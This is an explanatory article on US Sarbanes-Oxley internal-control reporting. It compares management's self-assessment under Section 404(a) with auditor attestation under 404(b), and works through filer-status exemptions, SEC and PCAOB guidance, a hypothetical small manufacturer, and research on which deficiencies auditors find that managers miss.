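# Management self-assessment and independent auditor attestation of internal control

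## The two reports on internal control that US law requires

Every year the managers of almost every public company in the United States must tell investors whether the company's accounting controls work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test those controls and publish an opinion on them. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management report, and Section 404(b) requires the auditor attestation. Two companies may therefore both report that internal control was effective at year-end, even if an accounting firm has drawn its own samples and looked for failures at only one of them. The other company's conclusion comes only from the managers who built and run its controls.

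### Controls, weaknesses and restatements

At a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer, a clerk might enter each invoice, and a second employee must compare it with the order and the delivery note before approving the payment. This approval is a control. It makes it harder for the clerk to pay an invoice twice by mistake or to pay an invented supplier on purpose, either of which would make the company's recorded expenses wrong. The control can be badly designed, for instance if the clerk is allowed to approve their own entries while the second employee is on holiday. It can also be well designed but fail in practice, for instance if the second employee approves invoices without opening them.

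The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its publication *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* sorts controls by whether they affect a company's operations, its compliance with the law or its financial reporting, following a widely used framework from the early 1990s. One control often serves more than one of these purposes, but Section 404 concerns only financial reporting. Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures a company uses to keep its accounts reliable. The standard is reasonable assurance, which is well short of certainty. For example, two employees who collude can defeat an approval step however carefully the company designed it.

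The control fault that matters most in law is the material weakness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, added a definition of the term to its rules in 2007 through *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. A material weakness is a control fault, or a combination of faults, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. An error is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would be likely to think it significant.

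This definition is about what could happen. An approval step that nobody performs can be a material weakness even in a year when every invoice was genuine and every total in the accounts was right, so correct accounts do not prove that the controls worked. Material errors in the accounts are stronger evidence that the controls failed. When a company makes a restatement, meaning that it corrects accounts it has already published, a material error has usually got past whatever controls it had. A restatement can therefore cast doubt, a year or two later, on an earlier report that the controls were effective.

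Management's report and the auditor's opinion must each conclude that controls are either effective or not effective, and a conclusion of "not effective" makes the report adverse. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that a single material weakness rules out the conclusion that controls are effective. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress.) A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness. It deserves the attention of the people overseeing the company's accounts, but it does not make the report adverse, and the company generally need not publish it. So if managers judge the neglected approval step to be a significant deficiency, investors will read that controls were effective.

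### What Sections 404(a) and 404(b) require

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after major financial reporting failures, beginning in 2001, at companies including the energy trader Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The restatements and bankruptcies that followed hurt thousands of shareholders and employees. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley also required them to report publicly each year on whether those controls worked.

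Subsection (a) of the section, titled *Management assessment of internal controls* in the U.S. Code, directs the SEC to write rules requiring an internal control report in each company's annual report. In it, management must state that it is responsible for maintaining adequate controls and assess how effective they were at the end of the fiscal year. The SEC issued its rules in 2003 in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure*, and they went somewhat further than the statute. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Management's Annual Report on ICFR*, management must name the framework it used to evaluate the controls, state whether they are effective, and disclose any material weakness it has identified.

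Management has to disclose only the weaknesses "that it has identified", so a report that omits an undiscovered weakness looks the same as one from a company that has none. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Internal control over financial reporting* guards against unsupported assessments by requiring a company to keep evidence, including documents, that reasonably supports management's conclusion. Investors see the conclusion but not the evidence, which stays in the company's files.

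Because the reports cover controls as of year-end, a company that discovers in March that nobody is checking its invoices can still report effective controls for that year if it repairs the control and confirms by December that the repair works. Investors may still learn of the problem, since companies must also disclose material changes in their controls each quarter.

The company's own employees or consultants it hires do the testing for a management report. The report needs no separate signature. It is part of the annual report (Form 10-K for a domestic company), which the chief executive, the chief financial officer and a majority of the directors sign as a whole.

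Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements to "attest to, and report on" management's assessment, following the PCAOB's standards. The firm may not treat this attestation as a separate engagement. In practice, the auditor tests the controls, evaluates any faults it finds and gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective at year-end. The statute's wording suggests a narrower task, and the opinion once had a different form. The firm may combine this opinion with its opinion on the accounts or issue the two separately, and the company publishes them in its annual report alongside management's assessment.

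When the SEC (2019) proposed exempting some low-revenue companies from this second report, it described the auditor's attestation as a way to make management's disclosures about controls more reliable. It added that an auditor may bring out a weakness that management "had not identified or properly characterized." For example, management may miss the neglected approval step, or know about it and call it minor. An attestation could in principle correct either mistake.

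The Act created the PCAOB to supervise auditors. The PCAOB registers accounting firms, inspects their work, sets auditing standards and disciplines firms that break them, and the SEC oversees it. Nobody routinely inspects management's own testing in the same way unless the company needs an attestation.

A separate provision, Section 302, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to each sign a certification that accompanies the company's annual and quarterly reports. They certify, among other things, that they are responsible for establishing and maintaining internal control over financial reporting and that they have evaluated the company's controls and reported their conclusions. This gives both officers a personal reason to take the assessment seriously. The requirement applies to small companies as well as large ones and involves no outside testing.

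### Which companies need an attestation

Whether Section 404(b) applies depends on a company's filer status, a classification the SEC uses mainly to set filing deadlines. Filer status depends largely on the company's public float and annual revenue. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by insiders or controlling owners, and the company measures it on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. A company must also have been filing reports for at least a year before it can enter either accelerated category.

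An emerging growth company is a recently listed company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Companies in different size categories can have this status. It lasts roughly five years after the company first sells shares to the public, and ends sooner if the company becomes a large accelerated filer, reaches the revenue limit or issues more than $1 billion of nonconvertible debt within three years.

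The table shows the current categories. The shares come from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which proposes reducing the main categories to two. The shares are based on the status that companies reported in their annual filings for 2024.

| Filer category | Public float and annual revenue | Share of companies | Management report, 404(a) | Auditor attestation, 404(b) |
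|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | Float of $700 million or more | 35.4% | Required | Required |
| Accelerated filer | Float of $75 million to under $700 million, with revenue of $100 million or more | 10.6% | Required | Required |
| Accelerated filer that is also an emerging growth company | Same float range, with revenue of $100 million to under $1.235 billion | 2.1% | Required | Exempt |
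| Non-accelerated filer (may also be an emerging growth company) | Float under $75 million; or revenue under $100 million with float under $700 million | 51.9% | Required | Exempt |

Some invented cases show how the tests combine. A manufacturer with a float of $200 million and revenue of $300 million is an accelerated filer and needs an attestation. If it listed its shares only two years ago, it is probably also an emerging growth company and exempt for now. A drug developer with a float of $600 million and almost no revenue is a non-accelerated filer, so it is exempt even though its float is three times the manufacturer's. If its float rises to $800 million, it becomes a large accelerated filer and loses the exemption, whatever its revenue. The thresholds for leaving a category are lower than those for entering it ($60 million instead of $75 million, for example), so a company near a boundary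 does not change category with every movement in its share price.

An exempt company is one that must file a management report but need not obtain an auditor's attestation. The SEC's figures for 2024 add up to about 3,200 exempt companies, or 54 percent of the nearly 6,000 that filed annual reports on domestic forms. Together they accounted for less than 1 percent of all public float. More than a fifth of all companies had emerging growth status, which also brings an exemption, but most of them were non-accelerated filers and would have been exempt without it.

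Section 404 does not apply to registered investment companies, such as mutual funds, and the SEC has exempted issuers of asset-backed securities. According to Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, a newly public company generally does not need even a management report in its first Form 10-K. Its investors may not see a formal conclusion about its controls until the second annual report.

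### Auditing the accounts and auditing the controls

Exempt companies still have to hire a registered accounting firm to audit their financial statements and publish that firm's opinion on them. They are exempt only from the requirement for a separate auditor's opinion on controls. In comparisons of the two reports, an "audited company" is therefore one whose outside auditor examines its controls as well as its accounts.

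An audit of the accounts and an audit of the controls have different purposes. In the example of the company that pays suppliers by bank transfer, an auditor of the accounts checks whether recorded expenses are right. The auditor can do this fairly directly, by matching a sample of payments to invoices and bank statements and by asking suppliers what the company owes them. If the totals are right, it may matter little for this purpose whether anyone approved the payments. To audit the controls, the auditor takes a sample of payments and looks for evidence that the second employee compared each invoice with the order before approving the payment. A correct payment would fail this test if nobody had checked it.

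A company can receive a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse opinion on its controls in the same year. The auditor may have found errors that the controls let through, and the company may have corrected them before publication. The accounts are then sound, but only because the auditor caught the errors, and the auditor's sample may miss the next one.

In practice the two audits overlap, because an auditor who examines only the accounts must still consider controls. According to the SEC, the auditor must understand the company's controls well enough to judge where the accounts are likely to go wrong, which includes evaluating the design of the relevant controls and determining whether the company has put them in place. The auditor often does not have to test whether they operate as intended. Testing is necessary when the auditor wants to rely on a control to do less checking elsewhere,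 or when checking transactions directly would not yield enough evidence, as might happen at an online business whose systems process millions of small sales automatically. None of this work has to be broad enough to support an opinion on the controls as a whole.

If the auditor of an exempt company finds a material weakness while auditing the financial statements, it must report the weakness in writing to management and to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. Management must then consider that letter in its own assessment. An exempt company's management report may therefore reflect the auditor's findings as well as insiders' work, and a comparison of exempt companies with companies whose internal control is audited is between two groups that both have auditors. The auditor's letter is private, so whether investors learn of the weakness depends on what management writes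 in its report.

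## How management assesses its own controls

Managers choose how to evaluate the internal controls they report on. The SEC's 2003 rules required them to examine both how the controls were designed and how they operated, but left the method to each company. In 2007 the SEC published voluntary guidance on the method. Managers who follow it still have to decide which controls matter, how closely to test them and how serious any fault is.

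### Why the SEC wrote guidance for managers

Companies with a public float of $75 million or more had to start reporting under Section 404 for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2004. The detailed instructions available then were for auditors, in the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, and many managers followed them. GAO found in April 2006 that managers had largely based their evaluations on the auditors' standard, according to *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2006), the Federal Register document containing the SEC's proposed guidance for managers. Auditors are outsiders who must gather evidence about controls that other people run. Managers who copied auditors' methods could end up documenting and testing at length controls they already supervised every day.

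The early reports were expensive. When the SEC amended its rules in June 2007, it cited surveys of companies with floats above $75 million that put the total cost of compliance between $860,000 and $5.4 million per company. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, commenting on the proposal, estimated that management's costs could make up 70 to 75 percent of the total. About 6,000 smaller companies had not yet had to comply. Their first management reports were due for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2007, and the SEC wanted them to have their own instructions by then.

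The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) rests on two principles. Management should check that it has controls that adequately address the risk of a material error in the accounts, and it should gather more evidence about a control where the risk is higher.

Under a companion rule, an evaluation that follows the guidance satisfies management's duty. This provision is a legal safe harbor, and a company does not have to do anything special to claim it. Companies may also evaluate their controls in other ways, and those that already had a working method could keep it.

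Some lawyers and accountants who commented on the safe harbor complained that the guidance contained no objective criteria for proving compliance. Three consumer groups feared that managers would claim the safe harbor's protection for deficient evaluations. The SEC acknowledged that safe harbors typically set much more specific conditions but adopted the rule anyway. It added that whether an evaluation was sufficient would still depend on each company's circumstances, so a manager who applies the guidance carelessly cannot count on the rule for protection.

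### From risks to controls

Management starts the evaluation with the accounts, considering how accounting rules apply to the company's business and what could go wrong with each important figure. For example, a software company might record all the revenue from a three-year subscription in the first year, or a retailer might count stock that has been stolen. Management must also consider fraud, including the possibility that senior people will override the controls. The SEC notes that such overrides have produced false accounts at companies of all sizes. Identifying these risks may require specialists from several departments in a large company, but managers of a small company with simple operations may know enough from running it.

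Management then looks for controls that address each risk. It does not have to list every control, and if two controls each cover the same risk, it may evaluate whichever is easier to get evidence about. One check on the accounts as a whole can be enough. In the SEC's example, management need not examine any other control over interest expense if a check during the preparation of the year-end accounts would catch a material error in that figure. Broader influences, such as the integrity of senior managers, also matter but are unlikely to be enough to address a risk by themselves. Where a control depends on software, management also has to evaluate the safeguards that keep the software working properly, such as limits on who can change it.

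Management judges a control's design by asking whether the control would prevent or catch a material error if people carried it out as intended. If it would not, the control has a design deficiency, and management gains little by testing whether people perform it.

### How much evidence management needs

If a control is well designed, management also needs evidence that it works in practice. The amount of evidence depends on two risks. The first is that the figure in the accounts is materially wrong. This risk is higher for large amounts, estimates, complicated accounting and items susceptible to fraud. The second is that the control will fail. This risk is higher if the control is complex, requires judgment or has recently been assigned to someone new, or if senior managers can override it. Management needs little evidence when both risks are low, but more and better evidence when both are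 high.

The quality of the evidence depends largely on who checks the control. In a direct test, someone with a high degree of objectivity examines the control periodically. Ongoing monitoring consists of routine activities that show whether a control is working, including self-assessment by staff. The SEC uses "self-assessment" broadly, so it can mean an assessment by a manager who has no part in operating the control or by the clerk who performs it, though the clerk's counts for less. Monitoring alone may be enough for a low-risk control, but for a high-risk control the SEC expects either direct tests or monitoring by relatively objective people. If the monitors are not objective enough, someone independent of the control should normally test it as well.

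Daily supervision can also count as evidence, mainly in smaller companies. The people responsible for the assessment must know the control from taking part in it or directly supervising it. This knowledge may be enough where a few people run the controls from one place, but generally not where several layers of management separate the chief executive from the work. Managers who rely on it may not need a separate file of test results, since memos and emails can show what they supervised. Even so, SEC staff advised small companies in a 2007 brochure to keep written records of how the controls are designed, how management gathered and evaluated its evidence, and why it reached its conclusion.

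The SEC declined some commenters' requests for sample sizes and more worked examples because it thought companies would apply them as a standard, regardless of their own risks. The SEC also said that management cannot evaluate a necessary control only once every three years, although a good record in earlier years may reduce the evidence it needs this year. The evidence should normally extend to year-end. For example, a company might test a control directly in the summer and add a self-assessment in December.

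### Rating faults and reporting them

Management rates each deficiency by how likely it is to make the controls miss an error and how large that error could be. It does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage. Several small deficiencies that affect the same figure may together amount to a material weakness. The assessment covers errors in both the quarterly and annual accounts. A compensating control, another control that does the faulty one's job, can keep a deficiency from being a material weakness, but only if it is precise enough to catch an error that could be material.

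The SEC named four warning signs that should make management consider whether it has a material weakness:

- fraud of any size by senior management
- a restatement that corrects a material error
- a material error in the current accounts that the company's own controls would not have caught
- ineffective oversight by the audit committee

The SEC's proposal called the events on its list "strong indicators" of a material weakness. Some commenters objected that this wording created a presumption, and the SEC dropped the word "strong". Management may therefore examine one of these events and still decide that no material weakness exists.

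If management finds a material weakness that still exists at year-end, it cannot call the company's controls effective, even with an "except for" qualification. It may say that the controls are ineffective for specific reasons. The SEC suggests that, besides disclosing the weakness, management should consider describing its effect on the company's accounts and any plans to fix it. Some commenters wanted the SEC to require those details, but it left them as suggestions.

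Management cannot avoid a conclusion by leaving out an area it was unable to examine. Suppose an outside firm runs the company's payroll and refuses to provide evidence about its controls. If management has no other way to check the payroll figures, it must decide whether this lack of evidence is serious enough to report that the company's controls are not effective.

Management does not have to revise its earlier conclusion about its controls after a restatement, but it should consider whether its original disclosures to investors have become misleading and, if so, add to them.

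### A company with one accountant

Small companies often have too few employees to separate duties that should be separate. Commenters asked the SEC how to handle this, but the guidance contains no worked example. The following hypothetical case applies the guidance's general principles.

A listed manufacturer of water pumps has 35 employees and annual sales of $12 million. Its only accountant both enters and approves journal entries, the records that add amounts to the company's ledger or move them within it. Many entries record a bill or a payment, but others are manual adjustments, such as moving a sale from January into December. The accountant could make such an adjustment by mistake, or on purpose to improve the year's results, without anyone else's approval. Management judges that an error of about $100,000 in the annual accounts, or $40,000 in a quarter's, would matter to investors.

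The accountant's approval has a design deficiency, because it would not reliably catch the accountant's own errors even if the accountant never skipped it. Management can therefore leave it untested and look for another control. The chief financial officer understands accounts and cannot make entries in the ledger. Each month the accounting software sends her a list of all manual entries, and the accountant cannot edit this list. She compares every entry of $2,000 or more with the documents behind it and asks about any she does not understand. The smaller entries total only $30,000 over the year, so even if all of them were wrong in the same direction, the error would not be material.

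Her review cannot catch an entry that the accountant never made, because it does not appear on the list. If the accountant forgets to record a $120,000 supplier's bill in December, the company's reported expenses will be too low even though every entry on the list may be correct. She therefore also reads the bills that arrive after each quarter ends and looks for costs that belong to that quarter.

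Management now needs evidence that these checks take place and work. The table shows how the effort might vary across the company.

| Item in the accounts | Risk of material error | Risk that the control fails | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent on the factory | Low | Low | The finance chief's knowledge from checking each payment against the lease |
| Routine supplier bills | Medium | Low | Daily supervision, with a few direct tests |
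| Manual journal entries | High | Medium | The finance chief's monthly reviews, plus tests by someone else |
| Estimated cost of warranty repairs | High | High | Direct tests by someone independent of the estimate, including some at year-end |

The finance chief performs the journal-entry review and helps decide whether controls are effective. Her daily knowledge is useful evidence, but if it were the only evidence, she would be evaluating her own work in a high-risk area. The company could hire an outside bookkeeper for two days to trace 25 entries from several months, including December, to their documents. The bookkeeper should also confirm that the accountant cannot edit the list, because the review depends on that.

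Management must also consider override. The finance chief could order the accountant to record an invented sale and then approve it in her own review. To make this harder, the software could send the December list directly to the head of the audit committee, who would ask for the documents supporting the largest entries.

The company does not have to hire a second accountant, draw a flowchart of its purchasing process or copy invoices that are already in its files. If the reviews took place all year and the bookkeeper found no serious problem, management could honestly report that its controls were effective. The missing separation of duties would still be a deficiency, but the finance chief's review, a compensating control, would keep it from being a material weakness. Management might classify it as a significant deficiency and report it to the audit committee and the auditor.

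The answer changes if the finance chief only compares each month's profit with the budget. Monthly profit normally varies by as much as $150,000, so a $100,000 error could easily go unnoticed. Unless another control would catch the error, the company has a material weakness. It must then either start the fuller review early enough to confirm by year-end that the review works, or report that its controls are not effective.

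### The case for flexibility

Much of this evaluation depends on management's judgment. A less careful finance chief might decide that the budget comparison was precise enough, and investors would still read that the controls were "effective". Some commenters warned the SEC that companies would abuse this flexibility and perform inadequate evaluations. The credit rating agency Moody's and the consumer groups also complained that companies too often disclosed a material weakness only when they restated their accounts, which was too late to be of much use as a warning.

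Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, defended the approach before a House committee in *Testimony Concerning Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Small Business* (2007). He argued that managers of small companies, unlike outside auditors, tend to work with their controls every day and should be able to use what they know. At the pump manufacturer, a formal test of the rent payments would mostly repeat what the finance chief learns by checking them against the lease. The test would also cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. The SEC maintained that focusing on the areas of highest risk would improve many companies' evaluations and lead them to disclose weaknesses earlier. It also insisted that flexibility did not allow small companies to be less rigorous.

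The cost argument had some support. Computer Sciences Corporation estimated from its own experience that following the guidance could reduce a company's compliance costs by about 10 percent in the first year and by a further 15 to 20 percent after that. These figures are one company's forecast, and they do not show whether cheaper evaluations would find as many weaknesses.

The argument from managers' knowledge is plausible for routine work such as paying rent, but weaker for fraud by the managers themselves. An SEC advisory committee reported in 2006 that top managers of small companies oversee more of the business and deal more directly with staff, which increases the risk that they will override controls. A finance chief who works closely with the ledger can more easily notice a strange entry, but she can also more easily order one. When the SEC adopted the guidance, it could not know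 how small companies would use the freedom it gave them, because it had not yet required any company with a float below $75 million to file a management report.

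## What the auditor examines and what its opinion states

An auditor who attests to a company's controls, like management, looks for any material weakness that exists at year-end, and must use the same control framework. Unlike management, the auditor is an outsider and cannot use daily supervision as evidence that the controls work.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2007, sets the current rules for this work. The auditor must plan its tests to obtain reasonable assurance about whether the company has a material weakness. It does not have to search for smaller faults, so it may not issue a report stating that it found none. Since the same firm audits the accounts, it must also consider what any errors it finds there imply about the controls that missed them.

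### Choosing which controls to test

The auditor chooses which controls to test based on risk, as does a manager who follows the SEC's 2007 guidance. It works from the top down, starting with the accounts as a whole and company-wide controls, such as the audit committee's oversight, and then moves to the figures that could contain a material error. At a retailer, it might test the annual stock count but not the approval of stationery orders, because a failure in those approvals could not produce a material error.

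The auditor has less choice than management about whether to examine some areas. It must always evaluate the control environment, including the integrity of top managers, and the period-end process that turns the company's ledger into published accounts. The auditor usually tests that process after year-end, when much of it takes place. It should also pay particular attention to fraud, which controls are usually more likely to miss than honest error.

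To learn where errors could enter, the auditor often performs a walkthrough, which means following one transaction from its beginning until it reaches the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the person responsible what the procedure requires. The PCAOB wants these questions to go beyond the transaction being followed. For example, the auditor might ask a clerk who has just shown how she processes an ordinary invoice what she does with one that has no matching order, and her answer may reveal that nobody checks such invoices.

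### Testing design and operation

The auditor tests the design and operation of each control it selects, and checks that the people who perform the control have the authority and competence to do so. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest evidence: asking, watching, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. To test whether a second employee compares invoices with orders, the auditor can ask her, watch her do it, look for her initials on past invoices, or repeat the comparison on a sample of invoices. Repeating the comparison gives stronger evidence than her initials, which show that she handled an invoice but not that it matched its order.

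The auditor may not conclude that a control works solely by asking about it or because the accounts contain no errors, although an absence of errors can lower the auditor's estimate of the risk and so reduce the testing required. A control does not have to work perfectly to be effective, so one missed approval in a sample does not automatically make it ineffective. The auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works.

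Although the opinion applies only to year-end, the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before then. If the company replaced a faulty control in October, the auditor may test only the new one, if it has operated long enough to test. The auditor should also vary its tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

The auditor may use some work by the company's internal auditors, other employees or outsiders whom management has hired. How much it may use depends on their competence and objectivity and on the risk involved. It may not use the work of someone with little objectivity, however competent that person is. Management must confirm in writing that it did not base its assessment on the auditor's tests, because otherwise both reports could rest on a single examination.

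### The company with one accountant

The pump manufacturer described earlier would almost certainly be exempt, but suppose its directors buy an attestation anyway. Management concluded that the controls were effective because the finance chief reviews a monthly list of manual journal entries made by the company's only accountant, and because an outside bookkeeper's tests found no serious problem.

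The auditor would evaluate whether the finance chief's review makes up for the accountant both entering and approving these entries, and would not object to that overlap alone. The PCAOB's staff guidance for auditors of small companies, *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009), includes a comparable case. The finance chief of a video game developer reviews bank reconciliations every month to see whether an accountant prepared them on time and followed up any differences. Because she checks only that the work was done, the auditor does not expect her review to catch errors by itself, though it may justify less testing of the reconciliations. The pump manufacturer's finance chief compares the entries with the documents behind them, so her review could be precise enough to count as a control over the entries.

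To find out, the auditor might choose several months and repeat her comparison for a sample of entries. It might use some of the bookkeeper's work, but manual entries are high-risk, so it would need to do much of the testing itself. It would also have to consider whether the finance chief could override the controls, perhaps by asking other employees and by checking what the head of the audit committee did with the December list.

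The review also depends on the list being complete. In February the auditor walks through a $15,000 adjustment to the estimated cost of warranty repairs. The accountant dated it December but entered it on January 20, after the software had sent out the December list. The software selects entries by their accounting date, so the adjustment is missing from the January list too, and the finance chief never saw it. The auditor compares the whole ledger with the lists and finds nine such entries, totaling $130,000, all of which are correct.

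Management reported effective controls, but the auditor would probably disagree. The bookkeeper had confirmed that the accountant could not change the list, but had not checked whether anything was missing from it. Although the nine entries were correct, their total exceeds the $100,000 that would matter to investors, and next year's late entries could be larger. No other control is precise enough to compensate. The head of the audit committee receives the same incomplete list, and monthly profit normally varies too much for a comparison with the budget to reveal an error of this size. The rating still involves judgment, since an auditor might decide that nine routine entries are very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But if the auditor sees a reasonable possibility of a material error, it must give an adverse opinion.

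By February, the company can no longer repair the control for the year being assessed. If management says in its report that it corrected the list in March, the auditor must state that it gives no opinion on that correction.

Management and the auditor can also disagree when the auditor has found nothing new. Suppose management had relied only on comparing monthly profit with the budget. According to the PCAOB staff, a review is generally more precise if it uses detailed figures and if small differences trigger an investigation. Monthly profit is not a detailed figure, and small differences from the budget would not trigger an investigation, so the auditor would call the comparison inadequate.

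When the auditor finds a material weakness, it must tell management and the audit committee in writing before it issues its opinion. Management can then correct its own report. If it does not, the auditor must state in its published report that management's assessment omits a material weakness, and must describe the weakness and its actual and potential effect on the accounts. If the company restricts the auditor's work, for example by withholding evidence, the auditor must either withdraw or publish a disclaimer, which is a statement that it gives no opinion. Investors would notice either step, and a disclaimer must still describe any material weakness the auditor has found.

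### An opinion on the controls or on management's assessment

In a clean opinion today, the auditor concludes that the company's controls over its accounts were effective, in all material respects, at year-end. This is a direct opinion on the controls. An auditor could instead give an opinion that management's assessment of the controls is fairly stated.

Until 2007, auditors gave two opinions on internal control, one on management's assessment and one directly on whether the controls were effective. Rule 2-02(f) of Regulation S-X, part of the SEC's accounting rules, required the opinion on management's assessment, and audits under Auditing Standard No. 2 also produced the direct opinion. The SEC amended the rule in June 2007 to require only the direct opinion. The amendment took effect that August, and companies could file either form of report until auditors had to use the new standard,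 Auditing Standard No. 5.

The SEC explained that "assessment" meant management's published conclusion about the controls, not the process management used to reach it. An assessment could therefore be "fairly stated" even if management had done very little work. The table applies this definition to six cases.

| Case | Opinion on whether management's assessment is fairly stated | Direct opinion on whether the controls are effective |
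|---|---|---|
| The controls work, and management says so after careful testing | Clean | Clean |
| The controls work, and management says so after a careless evaluation | Clean, because the conclusion is right | Clean |
| The company has a material weakness, and management reports it honestly | Clean | Adverse |
| The company has a material weakness, but management reports effective controls | Not clean | Adverse |
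| The company has two material weaknesses, and management reports only one | Not clean | Adverse, with a description of the omitted weakness |
| The controls work, but management mistakes a minor fault for a material weakness | Not clean | Clean |

The third case is probably the most likely to mislead. A company with broken controls could truthfully announce that its auditor had given a clean opinion on management's assessment. The announcement would be good evidence that management had been candid, but an investor might think the auditor had approved the controls.

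A company can receive a clean direct opinion even if management evaluated its controls carelessly. If the pump manufacturer's controls happened to work but its finance chief had never tested them, the opinion would give investors good evidence about the controls at year-end but little about whether management would notice if they failed the following spring. The auditor does warn readers in the report not to project its conclusion into the future, because conditions may change and people may stop following procedures.

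### The argument over the statute

Section 404(b) requires the auditor to attest to "the assessment made by the management" of the company. Several commenters on the 2007 amendment, including the Institute of Internal Auditors and the European Federation of Accountants, argued that a direct opinion on the controls conflicted with these words. On this view, Congress could have asked for such an opinion if it had wanted one.

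Commenters generally welcomed the move to a single opinion but were about equally divided over which one to keep. Supporters of the direct opinion thought it gave investors more assurance and described the auditor's work more clearly. Opponents such as Nasdaq and Nike expected it to require duplicate testing and raise audit fees. They wanted auditors to concentrate on management's process and on the tests that management and internal auditors had already done. The National Venture Capital Association was among those who accepted that auditors would still have to test some controls themselves, but it expected far fewer tests.

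The SEC replied that an auditor who only evaluated management's work would not necessarily know enough to say whether management's conclusion was correct. The pump manufacturer's records, for example, would show regular monthly reviews and a bookkeeper's successful tests. An auditor who examined only those records could easily miss nine entries that were never on the list.

The SEC also pointed to Section 103 of the same Act, which requires the auditor to describe the scope of its testing of the company's controls, present its findings, evaluate whether the controls provide reasonable assurance about the accounts, and describe any material weaknesses. Section 103 refers to this testing as "required by section 404(b)". That phrase is hard to reconcile with the view that Section 404(b) calls only for a review of management's process, so the SEC's reading seems stronger on this point.

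Section 103 is a weaker reason for dropping the opinion on management's assessment, since the SEC could have kept both opinions. The SEC dropped it because, in its view, a direct opinion "necessarily conveys" whether the assessment is fairly stated. This is true of the overall conclusion, because a reader can see when management reports effective controls and the auditor does not. But if management reports only one of two weaknesses, both reports will conclude that the controls are ineffective, and comparing those conclusions will not reveal the omission. The reader can learn of it from the auditor's report, which must describe any weakness that management omitted. As the SEC noted, the auditor must still check management's report and modify its own if management's assessment is not fairly stated.

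The amended rule calls the auditor's report an attestation report on internal control and does not mention management's assessment. The opening paragraph of the PCAOB's standard still uses the older phrase, describing the work as an audit of "management's assessment". Despite that wording, the auditor now examines the controls and reaches its own opinion before checking whether management's report contains what the SEC requires.

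### When an exempt company's auditor notices a weakness

The auditor of an exempt company gives neither opinion. According to the PCAOB staff, auditors of small companies' accounts have historically done little or no testing of controls. They may still find a weakness, for instance when they trace an error in the accounts to a check that nobody performed.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1305*, the auditor must send a letter to management and the audit committee before it issues its report on the accounts. The letter must cover both significant deficiencies and material weaknesses and distinguish between them. The auditor has no explicit duty to evaluate the audit committee, but if it becomes aware that the committee's oversight is ineffective, it must write to the full board. The letter must also state that the audit was not meant to provide assurance about the controls and that the letter is only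 for people within the company.

A letter reporting no problems could easily give false comfort. The auditor is not allowed to write that it found no significant deficiencies. It may write that it noticed no material weaknesses, but the model letter in the PCAOB's Auditing Interpretation 12 (*AI 12*) states that the audit "would not necessarily disclose" all of them. If management decides to publish or cite such a letter, the auditor should explain that the letter is for internal use and that readers could misunderstand it.

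Management might also receive a letter describing a material weakness and then publish a report that says there are none. The PCAOB's *AI 20* says the auditor should discuss the conflict with the company. If the auditor concludes that the published report contains a material misstatement of fact, it must consider what else to do. The rule's 1975 wording, which the PCAOB amended for fiscal years beginning in or after mid-December 2012, suggested writing to the client and consulting a lawyer, neither of which would inform investors. If the company's internal control were audited, the auditor would have to describe the same weakness in its published opinion.

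Without an attestation, the gap in the pump manufacturer's list might therefore remain unknown. An auditor of the accounts must examine journal entries for signs of fraud, so it might well look at some of the nine late adjustments. It would compare them with their documents, find them correct and perhaps have no reason to ask whether the finance chief had seen them. Even if it found the gap and called it a material weakness in its letter, investors would normally learn of it only if management agreed with that rating.

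## What auditors find that management missed, and what auditors miss

In the hypothetical pump manufacturer example, the auditor found nine journal entries that management's tests had missed. It is hard to tell from public filings how often this happens at real companies, because companies publish only their material weaknesses and do not have to state who noticed them first.

### Faults that the auditor found first

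Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham of Bentley University avoided this problem in a 2011 study in *The Accounting Review* by using samples from several audit firms. The samples covered 2004 and 2005, when larger companies were new to Section 404. According to Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls*, they found that auditors, not managers, had detected 72 percent of the control deficiencies. Managers often rated the deficiencies they did detect as less severe than the auditor did.

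Many of these faults must have been fairly minor, since Bedard and Graham found many of them at companies with clean opinions on their controls. The 72 percent therefore includes many faults investors would never have read about. The auditor's share of material weaknesses alone could be higher or lower than that.

The finding about ratings probably matters more to investors, because a rating one step too mild can turn an adverse management report into a clean one. Who found the fault also matters less here, because managers and auditors were rating the same one. They may have disagreed in good faith, and the auditor was not necessarily right. Auditors who fear blame for a missed weakness have a reason to rate harshly, and managers have a reason to rate mildly.

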